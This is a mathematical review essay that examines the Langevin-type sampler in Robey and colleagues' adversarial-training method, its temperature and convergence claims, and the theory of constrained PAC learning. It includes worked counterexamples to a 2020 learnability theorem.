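Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model for the worst data distribution within some distance of the observed one. Proposition 3.1 has this form. Drawing a data point and then a perturbation from $\lambda$ gives a distribution of perturbed data, and maximising over $\lambda$ searches for the most harmful one. Moro and Chamon therefore call the supremum a distributionally robust loss.

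When $\Delta$ is a ball of radius $\varepsilon$, the relevant distance between the data distribution and a perturbed one is the infinity-Wasserstein distance. This is the farthest that any probability mass has to move to turn one distribution into the other, under the plan that makes this farthest move as short as possible. *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data* (2025) uses this distance to keep a distribution of adversarial examples within $\varepsilon$ of the natural samples. Other versions of distributionally robust optimisation limit the average distance moved instead, so an attacker could move one image by $10\varepsilon$ and leave nine others untouched. Proposition 3.1 does not allow this because it limits every perturbation separately.

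Robey and colleagues describe the connection differently, listing distributionally robust optimisation beside data augmentation as something that particular suboptimal choices of $\lambda$ recover. The appendix they cite for details derives the augmentation methods but not distributionally robust optimisation, and the dissertation repeats the statement without a derivation. A fixed $\lambda$ can't express distributionally robust optimisation, since it leaves no distribution to maximise over. Distributionally robust optimisation corresponds instead to the full maximisation, with or without densities, because the most harmful distribution within reach moves each data point to its own worst perturbation.

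## Drawing perturbations with Langevin-type sampling

The closed form gives a density over perturbations for each data point, but training requires samples from it. Robey and colleagues draw them with a variant of Langevin Monte Carlo, which produces random samples by adding noise to gradient steps. At the noise level they report, however, the method behaves almost exactly like PGD.

### The target of the sampler

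The optimal density of the smoothed problem is proportional to $[\ell(\delta)-\tau]_+$. Robey and colleagues avoid sampling from it for three reasons. The threshold $\tau$ and the scale $\gamma$ are unknown in advance. The scale may be arbitrarily close to zero, in which case the density is nonzero only on a vanishingly small set. They also describe the density as discontinuous whenever $\tau\neq0$, which would make it hard to sample in high dimensions. They therefore set $\tau=0$ and sample from the density proportional to the loss.

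The third reason isn't quite right. If the loss is continuous, $[\ell(\delta)-\tau]_+$ falls to zero without a jump, with only a kink at the threshold. The problem is that the density is zero everywhere below the threshold, so a method that uses its slope has no direction to follow there.

Where the loss $\ell$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$, the gradient of $\log(\ell-\tau)$ is $\nabla\ell/(\ell-\tau)$, which points in the same direction as $\nabla\ell$. A sampler that uses only the signs of the gradient and adds very little noise would therefore produce much the same perturbations for any threshold.

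### Langevin Monte Carlo

To sample from a density $q$, Langevin Monte Carlo starts anywhere and repeats the step

$$\delta\leftarrow\delta+\eta\,\nabla\log q(\delta)+\sqrt{2\eta}\,z,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $z$ is a fresh vector of standard normal noise. The gradient term pulls $\delta$ towards regions of high density and the noise scatters it. After many small steps the two effects balance, and the positions that $\delta$ visits are distributed approximately according to $q$. The method doesn't need the constant that makes $q$ integrate to 1, because the logarithm turns a constant factor into a constant term, whose gradient is zero. This matters here, since nobody can integrate a network's loss over 3,072 dimensions.

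For example, if $q$ is the standard normal density in one dimension, then $\nabla\log q(\delta)=-\delta$ and the step is $\delta\leftarrow(1-\eta)\delta+\sqrt{2\eta}\,z$. The variance converges to the solution of $v=(1-\eta)^2v+2\eta$, which is $v=1/(1-\eta/2)$. With $\eta=0.1$ this is 1.05 instead of the correct value of 1. The chain therefore converges to a slightly wrong distribution, and the error vanishes as the step size shrinks. The Metropolis–Hastings correction, which adds a test to accept or reject each move, would remove the error, but Robey and colleagues leave it out, as users of Langevin methods commonly do.

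A temperature $T$ controls the noise through the term $\sqrt{2\eta T}\,z$, which makes the variance in the example $T/(1-\eta/2)$. In general, the chain targets a density proportional to $q^{1/T}$. This density is $q$ itself at $T=1$ and concentrates around the highest peak of $q$ as $T$ falls.

Perturbations must also stay inside $\Delta$. Bubeck, Eldan and Lehec (2015) handled such constraints in *Sampling from a log-concave distribution with Projected Langevin Monte Carlo* by projecting every step back onto the allowed set, as PGD does.

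### How a Laplace prior produces a sign

The step above contains no sign function, whereas PGD does. Robey and colleagues get one by deriving their sampler from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method treats $\delta$ as the position of a particle on a landscape of height $U(\delta)=-\log q(\delta)$, so likely perturbations lie in the valleys. The particle also has a momentum $r$, drawn at random with density proportional to $e^{-K(r)}$, where $K$ is the kinetic energy. It moves according to Hamilton's equations:

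$$\frac{d\delta}{dt}=\nabla K(r),\qquad \frac{dr}{dt}=-\nabla U(\delta)=\nabla\log q(\delta).$$

This motion preserves the joint density $e^{-K(r)-U(\delta)}$, so if we repeatedly let the particle roll for a while and then give it a new random momentum, its positions will follow $q$ in the long run.

A computer has to take finite steps. The leapfrog method updates the momentum for half a time step $h/2$, then the position for a full step $h$, then the momentum for another half step. If the momentum is redrawn after every leapfrog step, the last half step has no effect, and the position changes by

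$$\delta\leftarrow\delta+h\,\nabla K\Big(r+\tfrac{h}{2}\nabla\log q(\delta)\Big).$$

For Gaussian momentum, $K(r)=\tfrac12\|r\|^2$ and $\nabla K(r)=r$. The step becomes $\delta+\tfrac{h^2}{2}\nabla\log q(\delta)+h\,r$, which is the Langevin step with $\eta=h^2/2$.

For Laplace momentum, whose density falls off as $e^{-|r_i|}$ in each coordinate, $K(r)=\sum_i|r_i|$ and $\nabla K(r)=\operatorname{sign}(r)$. Every coordinate of the particle then moves at the same speed, and its momentum decides only the direction. Multiplying the argument of the sign by the positive number $2/h$ changes nothing, so the step is

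$$\delta\leftarrow\delta+h\,\operatorname{sign}\Big[\nabla\log q(\delta)+\tfrac{2}{h}\,r\Big].$$

The rule that Robey and colleagues state in their main text has the same form:

$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi_\Delta\Big[\delta+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big[\nabla_\delta\log\ell_{\text{pert}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)+\sqrt{2\eta T}\,z\big]\Big],\qquad z\sim\text{Laplace}.$$

Here $\ell_{\text{pert}}$ is the loss that guides the search, which may differ from the training loss. The noise coefficient, however, is the one from the Gaussian case. A leapfrog step of size $\eta$ at temperature $T$ instead has the coefficient $2T/\eta$, which grows as the step shrinks.

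The derivation in the appendix also contains two slips. It defines $U$ as minus the log density but then adds the gradient of $U$, which would move $\delta$ towards less likely perturbations. It also counts the temperature twice, in the spread of the noise and in the noise coefficient. The main text avoids both slips but still has the mismatch between the Laplace step and its noise coefficient.

### PGD as the limit without noise

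At $T=0$ the noise term disappears. Since the loss is positive,

$$\operatorname{sign}\nabla\log\ell=\operatorname{sign}\frac{\nabla\ell}{\ell}=\operatorname{sign}\nabla\ell.$$

Dividing by a positive number can't change a sign, so the update is the PGD step. A single step of size $\varepsilon$ from $\delta=0$ is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence for $\ell_{\text{pert}}$, so their sampler without noise is PGD applied to the TRADES penalty.

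The algorithm printed in the same paper omits the sign function and adds $\eta\nabla\log\ell_{\text{pert}}$ and Laplace noise directly to $\delta$, so it differs from the sampler that the Laplace derivation yields. Without noise, it is ordinary projected gradient ascent on the log loss. Laplace noise of unit scale has variance 2, so for small steps the algorithm acts like Gaussian Langevin dynamics at temperature $2T$.

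Two things suggest that the sign belongs in the algorithm. First, Robey and colleagues state that the algorithm's limit is FGSM or PGD, which is true only with the sign. Second, without the sign, the steps would probably be too small to produce a strong attack. Suppose the strongest attack on a CIFAR-10 image multiplies the loss by $e\approx2.7$ and the log loss rises evenly along the way. The 3,072 partial derivatives of the log loss then have an average size of $1/(3072\times0.031)\approx0.01$. With a step of 2/255, as in their PGD baseline, the rule without the sign would move a colour value by about 0.00008 per step, so ten steps would cover a fortieth of the allowed distance. Training against such a weak attack would hardly make a network robust, so the experiments must have used either the sign or a much larger step.

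### The temperature behind the reported noise

Robey and colleagues tried noise coefficients $\sqrt{2\eta T}$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-1}$. Robust performance began to fall above $10^{-4}$, and they used $10^{-4}$ on CIFAR-10 and $10^{-3}$ on MNIST. They don't list the sampler's step size. If it equals the PGD baseline's 2/255 on CIFAR-10, then

$$T=\frac{(10^{-4})^2}{2\times2/255}\approx6.4\times10^{-7},\qquad \frac1T\approx1.6\text{ million}.$$

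Gaussian Langevin dynamics with this much noise would target a density proportional to the loss raised to the power 1.6 million. A perturbation whose loss is 1% below the maximum would have a density about $10^{6800}$ times smaller than the peak's. For MNIST, where the PGD step is 0.1, the power is 200,000. The correct coefficient for the Laplace step, $2T/\eta$, gives similar values on CIFAR-10, with $T\approx3.9\times10^{-7}$ and a power of about 2.5 million.

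Typical samples can lie away from the peak, even though the density at each point there is small, because that region has far more volume than the region near the peak. For the evenly rising log loss, the coordinates are independent, and each has a density that grows exponentially towards one edge of its range. The average rise in log loss is then exactly a fraction $\coth k-1/k$ of the largest possible rise, with $k=1/(3072\,T)$.

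| Temperature T | Power 1/T | Average rise in log loss, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 10⁻² | 100 | 1.1% |
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 10.8% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 | 69.6% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 | 96.9% |
| 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 million | 99.8% |

At $T=1$, where the sampler would follow the density proportional to the loss, its perturbations would do barely more harm than uniform noise. The tent example in 3,072 dimensions also suggested this. At the temperature implied by the reported noise, samples come within 0.2% of the worst case, which makes them useful for adversarial training but nearly the same as the perturbations PGD would find.

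The signed rule shows the same contrast in a single step. For a partial derivative of 0.01, a faithful Laplace sampler at $T=1$ with a step of 2/255 moves that coordinate uphill with a probability of 50.002%, so it is almost a random walk. With the reported coefficient, noise reverses the sign with probability $\tfrac12e^{-0.01/0.0001}$, about $10^{-44}$. Noise is likely to reverse the sign only where the derivative is close to zero. If the derivatives follow a normal distribution with an average size of 0.01, about nine of the 3,072 coordinates move the wrong way at each step.

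These figures depend on how the software scales the gradient. The printed algorithm differentiates each example's own loss, but programs often average the loss over a batch first. Averaging doesn't affect PGD, which uses only the sign of each derivative. When noise is added before the sign is taken, however, averaging over 128 examples makes every derivative 128 times smaller relative to the noise. In the same model, noise would then reverse about a quarter of the signs. The power would still be about 20,000, so the target would remain very far from the density proportional to the loss.

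The reported sweep fits smaller derivatives better than the ones assumed here. With the assumed derivatives, a coefficient of $10^{-3}$ reverses only 3% of signs, which seems too few to make training noticeably worse. Averaging over 128 examples makes the derivatives smaller, and the same coefficient then reverses 46% of signs, which makes the attack little better than random. Robustness began to fall once the noise exceeded a small value, but Robey and colleagues report no accuracies from the sweep that would show whether a little noise is better than none.

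### Sampling or noisy ascent

Formally, any positive temperature defines a sampler. Bubeck and colleagues distinguish sampling from optimisation by the size of the noise. The variance of the noise in their chain equals the step size, whereas stochastic gradient descent with noise of smaller order finds the minimum if its steps shrink fast enough. If DALE used Gaussian instead of Laplace noise and dropped the sign operation, its noise variance would be $10^{-8}$, almost 800,000 times smaller than the step size. DALE's steps don't shrink, so this result doesn't apply exactly, but for a few steps "noisy gradient ascent" is the better description. Robey and colleagues themselves remark that each Langevin iteration is effectively a step of noisy projected gradient ascent.

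The difference matters most when the loss has several peaks. In the linear form of the problem, probability can jump between peaks, but a Langevin chain moves a single perturbation through the space and has to cross the valley between them. The expected crossing time for Gaussian Langevin dynamics grows roughly as $e^{b/T}$, where $b$ is the depth of the valley in log loss. Even for a shallow valley of depth 0.1, the exponent at DALE's temperature is about 157,000, so the chain stays near whichever peak it climbs first, as PGD does.

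Raising the temperature to 1 would make the crossing easy, but a much simpler method could then do the sampling. Daeijavad and Asoodeh (2026), in *Local and Global Contraction Principles for MCMC Mixing*, discuss independent Metropolis–Hastings, which proposes each new point independently of the current one, then accepts or rejects it. To sample from the density proportional to the loss, it could propose a uniformly random perturbation and accept it with probability $\min(1,\ell_{\text{new}}/\ell_{\text{old}})$, without computing any gradients.

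If the largest loss is $W$ times the average loss under uniform noise, then by a classical bound each proposal multiplies the distance to the target distribution by at most $1-1/W$. For the evenly rising log loss, $W$ is about 2.7, and ten proposals bring the chain within about 1% of the target. Robey and colleagues justify Hamiltonian methods on the grounds that these methods can overcome the curse of dimensionality. But for the density they say they sample, dimension is a minor obstacle as long as random noise sometimes produces a loss comparable to the maximum.

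Robey and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that their perturbations differ from PGD's. They projected MNIST perturbations from the last iteration of training onto the two directions in which the images vary most. DALE's perturbations varied less along the second direction than those of PGD and FGSM, and Robey and colleagues take this as a sign that DALE finds stronger attacks. But the loss needn't rise fastest in the directions where the data vary most. The methods also optimise different objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise. Comparing the losses that the DALE and PGD searches reach on the same fixed network would test the claim directly.

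### Does the sampler converge?

Robey and colleagues argue that their sampling procedure approaches the true distribution if the density is log-concave, and they give "the softmax output of a CNN" as an example. A CNN is a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, and softmax turns its final scores into class probabilities. From this convergence to the true distribution, they infer that the bias of the sampled gradients can be made arbitrarily small. They conclude that training converges to a neighbourhood of the optimum if the loss is also convex in the network's weights.

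A density is log-concave if its logarithm is concave. The set of points where it exceeds any given level is then convex, so it has no separate peaks. Bubeck and colleagues proved convergence for log-concave densities, assuming bounds on the slope of the log density and on how fast that slope changes. They compare the chain with a continuous random motion that reflects off the boundary of the allowed set. One can couple the randomness of two copies of this motion so that they meet even if they start at different points. This argument relies on both the set and the negative log density being convex.

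The softmax example doesn't establish the condition. The log of a softmax probability is concave in the network's final scores, but those scores are complicated functions of the image. In addition, the sampler targets the loss rather than the softmax probability.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the density proportional to the cross-entropy loss (minus the log of the true label's probability) is log-concave. With three classes, it may not be. Suppose the scores of the two wrong classes, relative to the true one, are $-3+t$ and $-3-t$, where the attacker controls $t$. The loss is 0.095 at $t=0$ and 0.318 at both $t=2$ and $t=-2$. The attacker can push the image towards either wrong class, so the loss is high in two regions and dips between them.

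With the divergence that Robey and colleagues use on CIFAR-10, log-concavity almost inevitably fails. The divergence is zero at $\delta=0$, where the output hasn't changed, so the density is zero there too. If two opposite perturbations both change the output, the density is positive at both and zero halfway between them, which log-concavity rules out whatever the network's architecture.

Even for log-concave densities, the number of steps proven to be sufficient is enormous. Bubeck and colleagues' theorem assumes that the allowed set contains a ball of radius 1 and lies inside a ball of radius $R$. The cube of perturbations in $n$ dimensions, scaled to meet this assumption, has $R=\sqrt n$. Their bound grows as $R^6n^7=n^{10}$ for the uniform density and at least as $R^6n^{12}=n^{15}$ for other densities. For $n=3072$ these come to about $10^{35}$ and $10^{52}$, ignoring constants, logarithmic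 factors and the dependence on the required accuracy. DALE takes at most twenty steps in the reported experiments.

These are upper bounds, and Bubeck and colleagues aimed for the simplest analysis that gives a polynomial bound. In their preliminary experiments, the chain did at least as well as hit-and-run, a sampler with a proven bound of order $n^4$, which is still about $10^{14}$ for a CIFAR-10 image.

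Brosse, Durmus and colleagues (2017) gave explicit convergence bounds for a related method in *Sampling from a log-concave distribution with compact support*. The method replaces the sharp boundary of the allowed set with a smooth approximation. They too assume that the distribution is log-concave.

Later work has dropped this assumption. According to Daeijavad and Asoodeh's survey of earlier results, *Projected Stochastic Gradient Langevin Algorithms for Constrained Sampling and Non-Convex Learning* (2020) established convergence to the target for smooth, non-convex problems, measuring distance by how far probability mass has to move on average. Daeijavad and Asoodeh assume only smoothness and prove that their chain converges exponentially fast to its own long-run distribution, in several stronger measures of distance. That distribution differs from the target by the kind of error seen in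 the normal example, and they don't bound that error.

Their argument compares two copies of the chain at different points of the allowed set. Gaussian noise makes their distributions overlap, and this overlap brings the distributions closer at every step. Projection can't undo this, because applying the same map to two distributions never makes them easier to tell apart. The speed of convergence depends on the size of the noise relative to the diameter of the set after the gradient step.

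With DALE's numbers this gives no useful guarantee. The cube of perturbations has a diameter of about 3.5, and with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $10^{-4}$, the distributions of steps from opposite corners barely overlap. The guaranteed factor per step is therefore only about $10^{-66{,}000{,}000}$ below 1. Noise with a standard deviation of a quarter of the diameter would make the factor useful, but that is nearly 30 times the limit on each colour value. Projection would then set almost every coordinate to one of its two limits at random, and the chain's long-run distribution would depend little on the loss.

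The gradient of the log density also must not change abruptly, but many image networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, so their gradients jump. The logarithm of the divergence is unbounded near $\delta=0$. The theorems of Bubeck and colleagues and of Daeijavad and Asoodeh concern chains with Gaussian noise and no sign operation, so they don't cover the signed rule.

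## Limiting the clean loss, and what it means to meet the limit from data

Replacing the worst perturbation by a distribution addresses only the inner search. To deal with the drop in accuracy on ordinary inputs, Robey and colleagues add a constraint. Write $\operatorname{Rob}(\theta)$ for the robust loss of a model and $\operatorname{Clean}(\theta)$ for its clean loss. The problem is then

$$P^\star=\min_{\theta}\ \operatorname{Rob}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\operatorname{Clean}(\theta)\le\rho.$$

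The limit $\rho$ must be at least the lowest clean loss in the class, or no model can satisfy it. If $\rho$ is above the clean loss of the most robust model, the constraint has no effect and the problem is plain adversarial training.

The limit also applies to the loss, while users usually care about accuracy. With cross-entropy, a low enough average loss guarantees high accuracy. The model gives the true label of a misclassified input a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss on that input is at least $\log 2\approx0.69$. If the average loss is at most $\rho$, the share of errors is therefore at most $\rho/0.69$, and a limit of about 0.104 guarantees 85% clean accuracy. But a model with a much higher loss can also reach 85%, so a limit this strict may exclude models that are accurate enough.

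### The reverse problem

In 2020 Chamon and Ribeiro had set the problem up the other way round. They minimised the clean loss subject to a limit $c$ on the loss over attacked data:

$$\min_\theta\ \operatorname{Clean}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathfrak A}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\le c,$$

where $\mathfrak A$ is a distribution of adversarial examples. Chamon and colleagues also put the adversarial data in the constraint in 2021.

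Limiting the clean loss suits someone who has to maintain a certain level of performance on clean data and wants as much robustness as that allows. Someone who has to meet a robustness specification can instead limit the adversarial loss and minimize the clean loss.

The two versions also differ in how far one can trust the constraint. The clean loss on a sample can be computed exactly, but the search for the worst case may fall short. In the reverse version, a weak attack can therefore make a model appear to meet the limit when it doesn't. In the version of Robey and colleagues, a weak attack makes the objective inaccurate but doesn't affect the check on the clean loss.

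Chamon and Ribeiro's theory treats $\mathfrak A$ as a fixed distribution that one can sample from, and they suggest using adversarial attacks to sample from it. But an attack such as PGD computes its examples from the current model, so the examples change whenever $\theta$ changes. The assumption of a fixed distribution therefore fits attacks prepared in advance much better than attacks on the model being trained. A fixed distribution does allow a softer requirement than the worst case. They propose drawing the attack size $\varepsilon$ at random, for example from an exponential distribution, so that the classifier gets worse gradually as attacks grow.

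### A limit is not a fixed weight

Suppose a class contains only three models. The last column gives the Lagrangian, which is the robust loss plus $\nu$ times the excess of the clean loss over the limit $\rho=0.8$.

| Model | Clean loss | Robust loss | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 − 0.4ν |
| B | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 + 0.4ν |

A and B meet the limit, and B is the more robust of the two, so B is the answer. Minimising $\operatorname{Rob}+\nu\operatorname{Clean}$ with a fixed weight $\nu$ selects the same model as minimising the last column, since the two differ by $0.8\nu$ for every model. B beats A only if $\nu$ is below 0.5, and it beats C only if $\nu$ is above 2.5, so no fixed weight selects B.

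Letting the weight adapt doesn't help either. The lower bound from duality is the smallest entry in the last column. It peaks at 2.1, where the entries for A and C cross at $\nu=1.5$. The true value is 2.5, so the duality gap is 0.4. Just below 1.5 the minimiser is C, which exceeds the limit by 0.4, so the multiplier goes up. Just above 1.5 the minimiser is A, which is 0.4 below the limit, so the multiplier goes down. Training would alternate between C, which breaks the limit, and A, which gives up more robustness than necessary, and would never reach B.

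A plot of robust loss against clean loss shows why. The straight line from A to C passes through a robust loss of 2.1 at a clean loss of 0.8, and B lies above it. Minimising a weighted sum of the two losses never selects a point above such a line. The gap is the answer's robust loss minus the line's height at the limit, so it depends on the limit as well as on the class. Loosening the limit to 1.0 leaves B as the answer but lowers the bound to 1.8, so the gap is 0.7. If the limit is 0.4, the answer is A, any weight above 1.5 selects it, and there is no gap.

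Minimizing the clean loss under a limit on the robust loss changes none of this, because the Lagrangian is the same weighted sum up to a factor. With a limit of 2.5, B is again the solution, with a clean loss of 0.8. The best multiplier is 2/3, the inverse of 1.5, and it gives a lower bound of only 0.53 on the clean loss.

An adaptive multiplier therefore solves the constrained problem only where the duality gap is small. Its justification depends on a separate theorem, which shows that the gap vanishes for rich enough classes even when the losses are not convex.

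### What a guarantee on the sum leaves open

The same three models show why a learning guarantee for a weighted sum doesn't carry over to its individual terms. At a weight of 1.5, the sum $\operatorname{Rob}+1.5\operatorname{Clean}$ is 3.3 for A, 3.7 for B and 3.3 for C. A procedure that minimizes this sum exactly may return either A or C. Both satisfy the PAC guarantee for the sum, but the clean loss is 0.4 for one and 1.2 for the other.

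The sum gives only a loose upper bound on the clean loss. The attacker may leave an input unchanged, so the robust loss is never below the clean loss, and the sum is at least 2.5 times the clean loss. A sum of 3.3 therefore means the clean loss is at most 1.32, which is not enough to show that it meets a limit of 0.8.

### PACC and near-PACC learning

Chamon and Ribeiro's notion of PACC learning asks for a good objective value and for compliance with the constraints at the same time. Take a tolerance $\kappa$ and a failure probability $p$, both between 0 and 1. A class is PACC learnable if, for every such $\kappa$ and $p$ and for every choice of data distributions, some number $N(\kappa,p)$ of examples from each distribution is enough to obtain a model that, with probability at least $1-p$, satisfies both

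$$\operatorname{Rob}(\theta)\le P^\star+\kappa\qquad\text{and}\qquad\operatorname{Clean}(\theta)\le\rho+\kappa.$$

The general definition allows any number of constraints, each with its own loss and data distribution. It also covers constraints on individual data points, which must hold on a set of probability at least $1-\kappa$.

The model's clean loss may exceed the limit by up to $\kappa$. Someone who needs a clean loss of at most 0.80 can train with a limit of 0.78 and enough data to make $\kappa$ 0.02, but $P^\star$ is then the best value under the limit of 0.78.

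Near-PACC learning adds a fixed error $\kappa_0$ to the objective, so the first condition becomes $\operatorname{Rob}(\theta)\le P^\star+\kappa_0+\kappa$. More data shrinks $\kappa$ but not $\kappa_0$. In the 2020 paper, the fixed error arises because $P^\star$ may be defined over a very large class, such as all continuous functions, while the returned model comes from a smaller one, such as networks of a given size. The fixed error doesn't loosen the constraint, so a near-PACC procedure gives up only some optimality. The larger $\kappa_0$ is, the weaker the first condition becomes. Chamon and colleagues note that once $\kappa_0$ reaches the upper bound of the loss, every model satisfies the first condition, and the task is only to find one that meets the constraints.

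Chamon and colleagues also changed the first condition. In their version it is two-sided:

$$\big|\operatorname{Rob}(\theta)-P^\star\big|\le\kappa_0+\kappa.$$

The two-sided definition rules out a model whose robust loss is much lower than $P^\star$. Such models can exist, because slightly exceeding the limit on the clean loss may allow a much lower robust loss. Someone who only wants a robust classifier and accepts the tolerance would welcome such a model, so the one-sided definition is the natural one for them. The two-sided definition matters if one also wants to know $P^\star$ itself, to see how much the limit raises the robust loss.

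Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026), in *Everywhere Learning*, keep the two-sided condition and give an example where it differs greatly from the one-sided condition. The problem is to minimise $(\theta-1)^2$ subject to $\theta\le x$ for almost every $x$, where $x$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Since $x$ can come arbitrarily close to zero, the answer is $\theta=0$, with value 1. On a sample, the best $\theta$ is the smallest $x$ observed. If small values are very rare, for instance if $x$ falls below $u$ with probability $e^{1-1/u}$, the smallest of a million examples is typically about 0.07, which gives a value of 0.87. The constraint fails on only about one new input in a million, and the value is better than the true optimum, so the result easily satisfies the one-sided definition. Under the two-sided definition, it is off by 0.13, and this error shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log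 N$.

### The 2020 theorem

Chamon and Ribeiro state in Theorem 1 that, for bounded losses, a class is PACC learnable if and only if it is PAC learnable. The most obvious procedure is enough to PACC learn such a class. It replaces every average in the objective and constraints with its sample average and solves the resulting problem exactly. The number of examples needed grows at the same rate as without constraints. They conclude that constrained learning is as hard as unconstrained learning, though they stress that solving the sample problem remains difficult for neural networks.

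The proof relies on uniform convergence, which means that, with high probability, all sample averages lie within $\zeta$ of the true ones. The half of the argument that bounds the clean loss is sound. The chosen model meets the limit on the sample, so its true clean loss is at most $\rho+\zeta$.

For the other half, Chamon and Ribeiro write that near-optimality follows immediately. Spelled out, with $\hat\theta$ for the chosen model, $\theta^\star$ for the true optimum and $\widehat{\operatorname{Rob}}$ for the sample average, the argument would be

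$$\operatorname{Rob}(\hat\theta)\le\widehat{\operatorname{Rob}}(\hat\theta)+\zeta\le\widehat{\operatorname{Rob}}(\theta^\star)+\zeta\le P^\star+2\zeta.$$

The middle inequality holds only if $\theta^\star$ was available to choose, so it too must meet the limit on the sample. Nothing ensures that it does, whereas in unconstrained learning every model is always available.

The three models show the failure. B has a clean loss of exactly 0.8, so its average clean loss on a large random sample exceeds 0.8 about half the time. When that happens, the procedure discards B and returns A, whose robust loss is 2.7, compared with 2.5 for B. PACC learning requires the failure probability to fall below any chosen $p$, but here it stays near one half however large the sample is.

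### The counterexample from 2021

Chamon and colleagues constructed a case in which the sample-constrained problem fails with probability one. A model with weights $\theta=(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ outputs $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$, and the class contains only the models with weights $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The data involve two random numbers, $\tau$ uniform on $[-1/2,1/2]$ and $\alpha$ uniform on $[0,1/4]$.

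The objective is the average absolute output on inputs that are $(\tau,-\tau)$ half the time and $(0,\alpha)$ half the time. For $(1,1)$, the output is zero on $(\tau,-\tau)$ and $\alpha$ on $(0,\alpha)$. Since $\alpha$ averages 1/8, the loss is 1/16. For $(1,0)$, the absolute output is $|\tau|$ on $(\tau,-\tau)$ and zero on $(0,\alpha)$. Since $|\tau|$ averages 1/4, the loss is 1/8.

There are two constraints:

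$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\theta_1+\tau\theta_2\big]\le-1,\qquad\mathbb{E}\big[\theta_2-\tau\theta_1\big]\le1.$$

Since $\tau$ has mean zero, the constraints require only that $\theta_1\ge1$ and $\theta_2\le1$. Both models meet these conditions, so the best choice is $(1,1)$, with a loss of 1/16.

The average of $\tau$ over a sample is a number $\bar\tau$ close to zero. For $(1,1)$ the constraints become $\bar\tau\le0$ and $\bar\tau\ge0$, which both hold only if $\bar\tau$ is exactly zero, and this has probability zero. For $(1,0)$ they become $0\le0$ and $-\bar\tau\le1$, which always hold. The procedure therefore returns $(1,0)$ on practically every sample, with a true loss of 1/8 instead of 1/16, and more data never helps. Without the constraints, minimising the sample loss would find $(1,1)$ once there were enough examples.

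The example works because the constraints have no slack. Both models have $\theta_1=1$, so they meet $\theta_1\ge1$ with equality, and no model in the class is strictly feasible. The optimum also meets the other constraint with equality, and a sampling error that makes one constraint easier for it to meet makes the other harder.

Two details of the example need correcting, though the theorem still fails with both corrected. The calculation uses the same $\bar\tau$ in both constraints, so the two samples must share their draws of $\tau$. If the samples are independent, $(1,1)$ remains feasible when one particular average is negative and the other positive. This happens a quarter of the time, so the procedure fails on three samples out of four instead of all of them. Chamon and colleagues also state that the procedure is near-PACC for this problem with a fixed error of 3/8, but 1/16 is enough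 because the losses of the two models differ by only that much.

### What remains of the theorem

Only the claim about the procedure must be dropped. A simple repair is to loosen the limit on the sample by the sampling error, so that any model whose sample clean loss is at most $\rho+\zeta$ is a candidate. Uniform convergence then ensures that $\theta^\star$ is among the candidates, and the chain of inequalities above holds. The chosen model has a robust loss of at most $P^\star+2\zeta$ and a clean loss of at most $\rho+2\zeta$. This satisfies the 2020 definition, and the number of examples needed is of the same order as before. PAC and PACC learnability are therefore equivalent for constraints on averages, in Chamon and Ribeiro's sense of the term.

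Chamon and colleagues raise two objections to this repair. Loosening the limit may admit models with values well below $P^\star$, which violates the two-sided condition, and tight estimates of the sampling error are rarely available. The first objection applies only under their own, stricter definition, and the second is a practical inconvenience.

No procedure can meet that stricter definition if the number of examples may not depend on the data distribution. Suppose a class has only A and C, the limit is still 0.8, and C's clean loss is 0.8 under one data distribution and 0.8001 under another. C is allowed in the first case, so $P^\star=1.5$, but not in the second, where $P^\star=2.7$. To meet a two-sided guarantee with a small tolerance, a procedure has to return C in the first case and A in the second. Telling the cases apart takes on the order of 100 million examples, and the difference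 can be made arbitrarily small, so no number of examples is enough for every distribution. A one-sided guarantee avoids this problem because C is acceptable in both cases.

Results with the two-sided condition therefore need either a large fixed error or an assumption about the distributions. Chamon and colleagues assume slack. If the losses are convex in the model's output and the class contains every weighted average of two of its members, we can mix the optimum with a small share $\zeta/\xi$ of a model that has slack $\xi$. The mixture's clean loss is at most $\rho-\zeta$, so it passes the unloosened test on the sample. Its robust loss exceeds the optimum's by at most $\zeta/\xi$ times the difference in robust loss between the two models. With $\zeta=0.01$, $\xi=0.1$ and a difference of 0.5, this bound is 0.05. With a slack of only 0.01 it is 0.5, and bringing it back down to 0.05 takes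 about a hundred times as many examples. Slack isn't enough without convexity. In the three-model class, A has a slack of 0.4, but the class contains no mixtures of A and B.

Rahimi and colleagues conclude more generally that a number of examples that depends on the slack can't be the same for all distributions, because the slack is a property of the data distribution. They argue that the existing PACC results all depend on the distribution in this way, even where the definitions are worded as if one number served for every distribution. Their own definition explicitly lets the number depend on the distributions, and it returns to the one-sided condition.

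Papers published after the counterexample criticize the 2020 theorem mildly, if at all. Chamon and colleagues present the example without mentioning the theorem it contradicts. Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, cite it as evidence that sampling error causes trouble even with ordinary inequality constraints. Boero and colleagues say the 2020 guarantees rest on a weaker notion of learnability, which is true of the definition but isn't the error in the proof. Rahimi and colleagues (August 2026) still cite the 2020 paper for the consistency of the sample-constrained problem, though they add that this problem would be of little use by itself because it gives no way to compute a solution.

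## Why the duality gap can be small even for non-convex losses

The class with models A, B and C had a large duality gap. Chamon and colleagues proved that the gap is small if the data are spread out and the model class is rich enough, even when the losses are not convex.

A small example illustrates the main idea. A classifier must answer $a$ or $b$ on every input. Answer $a$ has a loss of 0 and a constraint risk of 1, while answer $b$ has a loss of 1 and a constraint risk of 0. The goal is to minimize the average loss while keeping the average constraint risk at or below 1/2.

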